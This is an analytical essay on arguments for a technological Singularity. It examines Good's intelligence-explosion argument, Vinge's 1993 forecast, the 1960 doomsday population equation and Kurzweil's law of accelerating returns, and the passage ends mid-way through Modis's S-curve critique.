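# The case for a technological Singularity: what its arguments establish and what they assume

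## What the Singularity claim says and what proof it needs

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical break in human history that would come if machine intelligence grew rapidly to far beyond the human level. The usual reason for expecting one is a feedback loop in which AI systems become good enough to help build better ones, which then help build even better ones. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. If it ran fast enough, AI progress that would otherwise take years could happen in months or less. Such a burst of progress is called an intelligence explosion, a phrase the British mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965.

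Philosophers, computer scientists and heads of AI companies have defended versions of the idea. Critics reply that the defenders show only that an intelligence explosion is physically possible, then treat it as feasible, likely or near. Whether that criticism is fair depends on which claim a defender is making, since people have used "Singularity" to mean several different things.

### Three claims under one name

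Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, distinguished three versions of the Singularity claim in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The claim of accelerating change is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so each century brings more change than the last. In its strong form, the claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough for a forecaster to predict when technologies not yet invented will arrive. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.

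The event horizon claim comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. Once minds smarter than human ones exist, the future becomes far stranger than most science fiction. Strongly put, it becomes wholly unpredictable, because anyone who knew what a smarter mind would do would have to be that smart already. The essay's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer: to know where it will move, you must play at its level. (You can still predict that it will beat you, which suggests that the strong form goes too far.)

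An intelligence explosion would be a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that raises intelligence. The strong form claims that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and that physical limits stop the process only after it has produced minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones.

The three claims support one another in their mild forms but tend to conflict in their strong forms. For example, a forecast that extends the historical growth curve of computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the event horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, in which progress outpaces the old curve. The claims also need different evidence. A chart of falling chip prices supports accelerating change but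 does very little to show that a machine can improve its own design.

What follows is mainly about the intelligence explosion, whose current versions are more specific than Good's. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. AI will probably automate the software loop first, and that loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. A software intelligence explosion would need only the software loop, in which algorithms, data and code improve while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. A "full-stack" explosion would need all three loops. Someone could reasonably accept the full-stack version and reject the software one.

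Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who say the growth would have to reach at least 100 to 1,000 times the human level. A thousandfold increase is therefore a convenient yardstick, although there is no agreed unit for measuring how many times greater one mind is than another.

### From possible to likely by a date

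A defender of the intelligence explosion might be asserting any of these, from weakest to strongest:

1. The idea does not contradict itself.
2. It is physically possible: the laws of nature permit it.
3. It is feasible: there is a known or specifiable route to it, with resources that people can get.
4. It is likely to happen.
5. It is likely to happen by a given date.

Sending people to another star is a useful comparison because the steps are easy to tell apart. The idea involves no contradiction, and it is consistent with physics as long as the ship stays below the speed of light. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is about 4.2 light-years away, so a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to get there.

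Whether the trip is feasible is a separate question. The Voyager 1 probe, which left Earth in 1977, travels at about 17 kilometres a second and would need some 75,000 years to cover that distance. At a tenth of the speed of light, every kilogram of the ship would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy, roughly the yield of a 100-kiloton nuclear bomb, and the crew would have to shed all of it to stop. Relativity doesn't help in finding an engine that can do this, and only engineering work can show that one exists.

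Even if the engine existed, somebody would still have to pay for the voyage and keep wanting it for decades. The Apollo programme last put astronauts on the Moon in 1972, and nobody returned in the next half-century, although the engineering had worked. So the likelihood of a voyage depends on money and motive, which an engine test can't measure. Predicting its date also requires knowing how long each stage of the work takes and which stages have to wait for others.

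The comparison with star travel is about the form of the proof, and self-improving AI may stand much higher on this ladder. The ladder also has one shortcut, which is a track record. Chip makers in 1975 could not have specified how they would make the chips of 2005, but their industry's track record supported a bet that they would manage it, and that bet would have won. So the lack of a blueprint does not refute a forecast. But a forecaster who has a trend instead of a route is relying on that trend to continue, and how reliable the forecast is depends heavily on the kind of trend.

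### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. The table shows how long each type of growth takes to reach a given multiple of its starting level, if the first doubling takes two years in every case and each later hyperbolic doubling takes half as long as the one before.

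| Multiple of starting level | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 | 6 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 8 | 14 years | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 | 30 years | 8 years | 3.75 years |
| 1,024 | 2,046 years | 20 years | 3.996 years |
| Infinity | never | never | 4 years |

The three cases are hard to tell apart for the first two years. After that, the hyperbolic case goes through its last thousandfold or more of growth within a couple of years, while the exponential case takes two decades.

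Exponential growth need not be explosive, though the words are often used loosely as synonyms. Thorstad points out that at 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take ten doublings, or about 20 years. That would transform the world within one working life, but the percentage growth rate would still be the same each year. An explosion that turns years of progress into months requires the growth rate itself to rise, which is why most writers on the subject assume faster-than-exponential growth.

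A hyperbolic model gives an infinite value at a finite date, so the formula must stop holding at some point before that date. People can therefore use the model without believing in infinite intelligence. The important question is how far the quantity climbs before the formula fails, which the formula does not determine.

### The population forecast of 1960

The date predicted by a well-known hyperbolic forecast has just arrived. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* (*Science*, 1960) that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

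They began with an assumption about feedback. Biologists usually suppose that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle, so that numbers level off in an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people might be different. People communicate and form coalitions against the hazards of nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate per person rise with the number of people, $N$. Solving the resulting equation gives

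$$N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}$$

where $t$ is the present date, $t_0$ is doomsday, and $K$ and $k$ are constants that have to come from data. The three researchers fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. They found $k$ = 0.99, $K$ = 179 billion and a doomsday of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. Since $k$ is so close to 1, the formula nearly reduces to a rule of thumb: the population is 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Each doubling then takes about half the remaining time. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the consequences: a doubling about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016, and every six months by the end of 2025.

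The equation fit the data well, with a typical deviation of about 7 percent across two thousand years. The forecast also seemed to become more precise as data accumulated. By the paper's calculations, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports the historian Alan MacEachern's view that the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, a generation after publication.

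The formula then failed badly. It puts the eight-billionth person at about 2004, but Hart (2026), in *News just in*, dates that milestone to 2022, by which time the formula gives more than 40 billion. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. By Hart's figures, the population took 121 years to go from one billion to two and 48 years to go from two to four, but the next doubling also took 48 years. The growth rate peaked at just over 2 percent a year in 1963, three years after the paper came out, and was below 1 percent by 2020, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

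The margin of 5.5 years did not cover any of this. It measured only how precisely the data fixed the date, assuming the formula was right and would stay right. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but less fair to the paper, which ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a social control that would cut the birth rate by about half and bring families down to just above two children. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s "doomsday" equation* (2026) as tongue-in-cheek, partly a demonstration that past data mislead when a system can regulate itself. Cohen says the choice of day was also a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

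Hyperbolic growth is not necessarily an illusion. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes a real feedback loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. On that account, the loop broke when population growth slowed even as technology advanced. AI might repair it, because a society that can turn money into artificial researchers no longer needs more births to get more research. This is a serious argument, but a defender now has to show that this new link between money and research will hold over many doublings, and two thousand years of census estimates cannot show that.

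### Four questions for every argument

A reader can put the same four questions to each argument for an intelligence explosion:

1. Does it give a mechanism, a cause that would make AI progress speed up?
2. Does it give a rate, so that "rapid" has a number attached?
3. Does it give a date, or a way of working one out?
4. Is there evidence for the mechanism, the rate and the date that does not presuppose the conclusion?

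Critics call it handwaving when a defender needs a step but supplies no mechanism, quantity or evidence for it. Not every argument needs a good answer to all four, but its answers must be strong enough to support its conclusion. Someone who claims only that an intelligence explosion is feasible, for example, doesn't need to say when it will happen.

The doomsday forecast does well on the first three questions, better than many forecasts about AI. It had a stated mechanism, a rate to two significant figures and a date with error bars. It fails on the fourth because the only evidence that more people would keep leading to faster growth was the population curve itself, and extending the curve assumed that the feedback would last. The forecast needed independent evidence, such as a study of how many children people have as they grow richer.

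Some scholars doubt that evidence of this kind decides much in the dispute over AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the prominent debates about AI's future are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about how technological change works, more than disagreements about the technology. That describes fairly well a dispute in which one person treats a rising curve as a law and another expects it to level off. It fits less well where researchers can measure parts of the mechanism, such as how much more effort each new improvement requires, or how much faster a laboratory works with AI than without it.

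## Good and Vinge: machines that design better machines

The early case for an intelligence explosion rests largely on a paragraph that I. J. Good published in 1965 and an essay that Vernor Vinge presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. Good described the feedback loop, in which machines design better machines. Vinge added a predicted date and described what people would see if he was wrong.

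### Good's argument in steps

Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing's prediction of 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and traces Good's own idea of a runaway back to 1959. The version that everyone cites came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only three sentences for it, which come apart into five steps:

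1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

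The first step is a definition, so it can't be false, but it doesn't show that such a machine could exist. The second is hard to deny. The third is a better inference than it may look. If people build the first ultraintelligent machine, it will be a far better designer than any of them, so it should be able to improve on their work unless they happened to build the best machine possible.

The gap in this argument is that Good compares the machine with a single person, whereas thousands of engineers contribute to a modern computer and draw on decades of other people's work. A machine could outperform any one of them and still be less capable than the whole group. Good (1962) partly answered this in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* by saying that several machines could link up closely enough to act as one, while human committees rely on speech. The owners of such a machine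 could also copy it, so the third step holds up fairly well.

The argument's problems start with the fourth step. The first three steps prove only that there could be a second machine, better than the first by some amount, after some length of time, though an article on Gizmodo describes Good's paragraph as "a simple and elegant proof". Good doesn't say how much better each machine would be than its designer, how long each design would take, or whether the gains would shrink as the easy improvements ran out.

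The table shows how much depends on this. Its four cases are invented, and all are consistent with steps 1 to 3. In each, the first redesign takes a year and produces a machine that is 10 percent better.

| Later gains | Later design times | Time to reach 1,000 times the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent each | Each about 9 percent shorter than the last | Just under 11 years |
| 10 percent each | One year each | 73 years |
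| 10 percent each | Each 10 percent longer than the last | More than 10,000 years |
| Each half the size of the last | One year each | Never: the total gain levels off at about 21 percent |

Good seems to have had the first row in mind. It assumes that a designer who is 10 percent better works 10 percent faster, on a task that stays equally hard. In the third row, each redesign is 21 percent harder than the one before, which more than cancels the designer's improvement. The last row is the most awkward for Good's argument, because every machine in it designs a better one, without end, yet the total improvement over the starting point stays below 25 percent.

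So Good's "unquestionably" doesn't follow. He had found a real mechanism, but whether it leads to an explosion or stalls depends on quantities he didn't specify, and the charge of handwaving is fair at that one step. Later writers tried to specify them, beginning with the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who modelled a series of doublings that take less and less time.

### What Good guessed about cost and timing

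Good had a reason to expect large gains, although he stated it in terms of cost. The scientist B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in August 1962 that building a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because having children is an easier way to get a human brain. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

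His 1962 essay shows where this optimism came from. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors were human for only about the last million. Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. Engineers could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

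This is some evidence, because if biology needed only a small change to get from an ordinary mind to a genius, engineers might also need only a small one. But evolutionary time is a poor measure of engineering difficulty, and the comparison stops at Newton. An intelligence explosion would consist of improvements beyond Newton's level, and the comparison gives no information about how hard those would be.

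In a note to the same essay, Good also considered the opposite possibility, wondering whether a brain above a certain size might face "insuperable problems of organisation", as companies and countries can when they grow too large. He preferred other explanations of why people aren't cleverer, such as that a bigger head would make them top-heavy. He also granted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He thought it "odds on" that there was none, which is a hunch and a much weaker claim than "unquestionably".

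His dates were also hunches, and both were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". By 1965 he was more cautious, saying that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

Good predicted the kind of machine much better than he predicted its timing. He warned readers that his 1965 paper was speculative and offered no blueprint. Still, he expected a very large artificial neural network, with enormous numbers of parts working in parallel, that would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement and have high linguistic ability. That is a good description of today's leading AI systems, apart from the miniature radio transmitters he hoped would connect the artificial neurons.

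### Vinge's four routes and one trend

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth, and listed four ways in which it might begin:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
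- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than creating AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in people.

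He also took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, which it would be if the routes were independent. With an illustrative 30 percent chance each, four independent routes would give a 76 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But by Vinge's own account the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 51 percent. The argument therefore depends heavily on hardware, as Vinge acknowledged. He based his thirty-year estimate "largely" on the steady improvement of computers, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec.

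To turn a hardware trend into a date, a forecaster has to know how much computing a human brain does. Vinge gives no calculation, but he reports a disagreement about this quantity at a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is very close to the window Vinge chose. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

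If hardware doubles in power every two years, it closes a thousandfold gap in 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66. So the date of parity ranges from 2012 to 2058, depending on a fact about neurons that nobody at the workshop could settle.

Predicting a date also takes more than estimating when hardware will reach parity with the brain. Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so machines would probably become self-aware only after the hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. He didn't estimate how long after parity that would be. The hardware trend therefore suggests an earliest plausible date, and the rest of the forecast depends on judgement.

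Vinge deserves credit for giving specific dates. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this sort of claim for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be pushed back indefinitely, so Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

### Why the pace should quicken

Vinge relied on a comparison with evolution to argue that what comes next would be fast. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they can only try things out in the world. People can run through "what if" questions in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argued that computers running such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. Superhuman minds could then create even more intelligent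 ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He imagined the aftermath in terms of a month or two, or even a day or two.

The comparison makes it plausible that a new way of searching for solutions can be enormously faster than the old one. But it is a single precedent, and we can't infer from it how large the next jump would be. Human what-ifs also work only as far as people already know how the world behaves, which they often have to learn by experiment.

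The economist Robin Hanson tried to get these claims examined properly. Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely tested any one idea. He invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, but Good was not among them. Vinge replied to each, and an open email discussion followed for two weeks that September.

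The philosopher Max More questioned whether superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI, and whether everything would then change within weeks at most. Vinge said the first objection was unusual, since most people he met found human-level AI harder to believe in than the step beyond it. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford raised the possibility of a "resistive term", some friction that would keep progress from accelerating without limit. Vinge said it would be interesting to see what form that took, and agreed that nothing would become infinite.

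Vinge conceded more in his reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had treated extremely rapid progress as one of several separate claims. Vinge called such progress "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and said he argued for it mostly by analogy with past progress. He still expected the transition to be very fast, but hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

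That left the speed without much support. Hanson (1998) pointed this out in a follow-up message in *Singularity*, observing that most thoughtful people would accept superhuman machines and an unimaginable world if the timescale were a billion years. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected the machines within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that, but he had offered no analysis to support this timing.

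Hanson's best guess at the underlying theory was that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He saw two problems with this, at least if economic growth is a fair measure of progress. Growth accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, though brains got no faster. During the twentieth century, computers became vastly faster, but the growth rate hardly changed.

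The first point shows that progress can speed up for other reasons, which Vinge could easily accept. The second is more damaging but not decisive, because the computers of 1998 did calculations for people who still did the thinking, so nobody had yet observed what happens when the thinker itself speeds up. Hanson's further remark is the hardest to answer. Even if faster processors do mean faster progress, Vinge never said how much faster, so his argument gives no basis for expecting the change to take years rather than decades.

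### What failure would look like

Vinge described in some detail what the world would look like if he were wrong about the Singularity, so it is unfair to dismiss his prediction as unfalsifiable.

Vinge wrote that we might never see a Singularity if neurons do far more computing than most people think, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds are sound. Hardware performance would instead begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. We would have some very powerful computers, but we would be unable to improve them further, and none would ever become conscious. He thought this would probably look like a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

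One hardware curve did flatten, almost on schedule. The clock speed of ordinary processors rose from about 60 megahertz in 1993 to nearly 4 gigahertz in 2004, and has not doubled since. But the cause was heat, and design work had little to do with it. Engineers automated a great deal of that work, since nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand. Chip makers also got around the heat problem by putting more and more processors side by side, so total computing power kept growing. (Good had expected a machine of this type, which he called "ultraparallel".)

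So Vinge's forecast passed a test it could have failed, but the test was mainly of the hardware trend. The forecast would also have passed in a world where chips keep improving and no intelligence explosion ever happens.

Vinge proposed a more revealing test in 1998. By then he thought the likeliest obstacle was software, and he gave it the form of a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law": the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. In symbols, if $E$ is effectiveness, $H$ is hardware power and $c$ is a constant,

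$$E = c \log H$$

If hardware doubles every two years, each doubling of $H$ adds the same amount, $c \log 2$, to $E$. Exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what the chips can do, and large projects would keep failing because of their complexity. Vinge didn't claim that the law was true, and he admitted that it meant little without a way to measure effectiveness.

He did say that programming methods would indicate which outcome was more likely. If programmers kept building systems by conventional engineering, with every step determined in advance, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods modelled on biology, the Singularity was probably coming, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in biological terms.

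That judgment proved right. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the strongest AI systems since then have been networks that developers train on data instead of programming line by line. This is evidence against the barrier Vinge feared most, but it doesn't show that such systems can speed up their own improvement.

Two of Vinge's other signs come closer to that. One was lasting technological unemployment, as distinct from jobs moving between industries. The other was that the most effective research organisations would no longer have a crippling shortage of scientists and engineers. The second bears directly on Good's loop, since it would mean that machines had begun to replace the people who design machines. Vinge put no number on either sign, so people can disagree about whether they have appeared.

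### The window in December 2026

The thirty years in Vinge's forecast ended in 2023, but the window he gave as a more careful version runs until the end of 2030. Nobody has yet presented a machine that meets Good's definition by far surpassing every human at every intellectual activity. The forecast is therefore still undecided, with about four years left, and some current forecasters expect superhuman AI within that time.

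It may still be hard to tell in 2030 whether the Singularity has happened, because the four routes set different standards. A machine that outdoes everyone at everything would settle the question, but a scientist working closely with an AI system is a less clear case. In 1993 Vinge already thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test, yet he didn't think the Singularity had happened.

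Even an undisputed success would confirm only the first half of his prediction. It would show that the hardware trend, combined with a lucky or shrewd guess about how long the software would take, had pointed to roughly the right decades. The separate prediction that the world would then change within months would remain untested until people could see how long the new machines took to design their successors.

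## Kurzweil: a date read off exponential trends

Vinge based his thirty-year estimate on the steady improvement of computers but, unlike the inventor Ray Kurzweil, never showed his calculation. Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach the human level by 2029, and since 2005 that the Singularity will come in 2045. By the Singularity he means the point at which people merge with machine intelligence and technical progress becomes too fast for an unenhanced human mind to follow. He derives both dates from a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, describes this law as Kurzweil's proof that the Singularity is inevitable, which is a much stronger claim than Vinge made.

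### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts from evolution. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods that the next stage uses, so progress speeds up. The first steps of life took billions of years, the new body plans of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Kurzweil counts technology as a continuation of the same process. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, while the World Wide Web took only a few.

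He adds a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. The percentage growth rate then itself grows exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth.

Kurzweil's evidence for progress in general is much weaker than his evidence for computing. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. But nobody has a way to measure a year of progress. For computing, he could plot the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers, and he found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

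The trend is also older than the microchip. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth technology in Kurzweil's series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. This is valuable to know because it means the trend has already continued after several technologies reached their limits.

### What the model assumes

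Kurzweil's mathematical model is short. He set it out in the 2001 essay and again, more carefully, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his best-known book. $V$ is the computing power that a dollar buys, $W$ is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and $t$ is time. He makes two assumptions, in which $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants:

$$V = c_1 W \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

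Ten times the knowledge gives ten times the computing power, which produces new knowledge ten times as fast. Knowledge $W$ therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, $dW/dt = c_1 c_2 W$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially.

That is only a single exponential. To get the double one, Kurzweil brings in $N$, the amount that people spend on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially too, as $N = c_3 e^{c_4 t}$. New knowledge now depends on spending multiplied by computing power per dollar:

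$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V = c_1 c_2 c_3\, e^{c_4 t}\, W$$

The growth rate is the part in front of $W$, and it rises exponentially. (The formula printed in 2001 has $t^2$ in the exponent, which makes the growth rate rise by a fixed amount each year. The 2005 version corrects this.)

The table shows how the result changes with the assumption. The last row is not in Kurzweil's appendix.

| How fast new knowledge arrives | Equation | Result |
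|---|---|---|
| In proportion to existing knowledge | $dW/dt = kW$ | Exponential growth |
| The same, with spending growing exponentially | $dW/dt = k e^{ct} W$ | Double exponential growth |
| Slightly faster than in proportion, through a network effect | $dW/dt = W + W \ln W$ | Double exponential growth |
| As a power of existing knowledge greater than 1 | $dW/dt = W^a$, $a > 1$ | Infinity at a finite date |
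| As a power of existing knowledge between 0 and 1 | $dW/dt = W^a$, $0 < a < 1$ | Slower than exponential growth |

Kurzweil's Singularity does not involve infinite growth, which he rejects because matter and energy seem to be finite and because a double exponential matches his data. In *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil 2005), he expects twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000 to take fourteen years, and the next twenty to take only seven. Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that taking this pattern literally soon leads to absurdity. It would if the intervals kept halving, since progress would then become infinite by 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and progress never becomes infinite.

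The bigger problem is in the first row. Kurzweil calls proportional growth a conservative assumption because innovations multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit design and a better processor layout each speed up the whole machine. This is true of innovations once they are found, but the model has no term for how hard it is to find the next one. If each discovery makes the next one harder, the exponent can fall below 1, and growth becomes slower than exponential even though knowledge keeps accumulating. This is plausible because chip makers have needed more and more researchers to keep Moore's law going.

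The double exponential also depends less on the feedback loop than it first appears. In the version of the model Kurzweil uses to explain his computing data, he gets the double exponential by assuming that spending on computers grows exponentially, but that spending can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

### How Kurzweil gets to 2029

The 2029 date combines a measurement, an estimate and an assumption. The measurement is the falling price of computing. Kurzweil fitted a curve to the twentieth-century data, in which $S$ is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys and $y$ is the year:

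$$S = 10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(y-1900)/100}\; -\; 11}$$

Everything on this curve after the last data point is a forecast. Kurzweil also changes what he counts from 2000 onwards, switching to the simpler calculations that neural networks use, which he says are at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimates that this difference equals about six years of progress on the curve.

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated how much computing a brain does by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶ for reproducing what each region of the brain does, and 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron in detail. He also noted that some estimates were 100 times lower than 10¹⁶, so the range runs from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹, a factor of 100,000.

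Kurzweil has a good reply to anyone worried by that range, which also applies to the dispute about neurons that Vinge reported. On a steep enough curve, even large errors delay the date only a little. In his model, if the brain does a thousand times more computing than he thinks, the date slips by only 9 years, and if it does a billion times more, by about 24. But this reply depends on his curve being right. If computing power per dollar doubles steadily every sixteen months, the delays become 13 and 40 years.

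On the fitted curve, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations a second in about 2023. Predicting human-level AI by 2029 also assumes that the software will be ready. Kurzweil calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". His main route to the software was to reverse-engineer the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, so he expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he says that researchers will have finished reverse-engineering the brain by 2029.

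This is the weakest step, because scans can get sharper without our understanding of what they show getting better. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out that Kurzweil argues software will develop quickly but never compares its pace with the hardware's or measures it in years. His argument has also been partly tested. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2011, about a year later than Kurzweil had predicted for supercomputers, but nobody had software with human-level intelligence to run on it.

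### How he gets to 2045

AI Impacts also reconstructs the arithmetic behind 2045, which needs four steps:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
2. The world will then be spending about $10¹² a year on computing, which will buy about 10²⁶ calculations a second.
3. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each also come to 10²⁶. So each year's new computers will match the whole of humanity.
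4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ by itself, so each year's new computers will match humanity a billion times over.

Kurzweil puts the Singularity at the fourth step because he doesn't consider the third a profound enough change. AI Impacts finds this hard to follow. If the computers made each year could think as much as everyone alive, that would surely be disruptive already, and Kurzweil gives no reason for drawing the line at a billion times that. So 2045 is when the amount of computer hardware crosses a threshold he chose. Whether crossing it changes anything depends on the software.

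The arithmetic also depends on growth accelerating sharply. Between the first step and the fourth, the computing power that $1,000 buys has to rise a billionfold in about thirteen years, doubling roughly every five months.

### What happened to the price of computing

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates and says the Singularity is on schedule. The book also gives the figures needed to check this. By Kurzweil's count, the computing power a dollar bought, after inflation, was about 11,200 times what it had been in 2005, and it doubled about every sixteen months.

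This is a remarkable record, and anyone who expected the end of Moore's law to stop the trend was wrong, but the gain is well short of the forecast. Doubling every year from 2005 to 2023 would have produced a gain of about 260,000-fold, and the fitted curve implies about 220,000-fold. If 2005 prices matched the curve, $1,000 in 2023 bought about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a twentieth of Kurzweil's estimate for a brain.

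A factor of twenty is small on this scale, but the growth rate is a more serious problem. In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that his data curved upwards even on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. He describes the line on his 2024 chart, which covers 1939 to 2023, as roughly straight. That fits exponential growth, but not the double exponential growth he saw in the earlier data.

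This affects the two dates very differently. At sixteen months per doubling, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second in about 2033, so the first step towards 2045 is on time. The fourth step comes 40 years later, in the early 2070s. Spending ten times as much would bring it forward by only about four years.

The 2024 book also describes a smaller event. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. The 2024 book instead predicts that people will extend their own minds "many millions-fold" by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud. That would still be an enormous change, but it is an easier target for the same date.

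### S-curves and chosen milestones

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) devotes a chapter to answering critics. One of the most persistent has been Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. Fisher and Severini note that his research supplied much of the book's data on the milestones of history. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis called the book one of the most serious on its subject but accused Kurzweil of "para-science", with loose definitions, unchecked data and no estimates of uncertainty.

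Modis mainly objects that Kurzweil has mistaken the lower half of an S-curve for an exponential. An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, then levels off at a ceiling. At a tenth of its final height, it is only about 10 percent below the matching exponential, so the two are indistinguishable in noisy data. Halfway up, it is at half the exponential's value, and after that the gap widens quickly.

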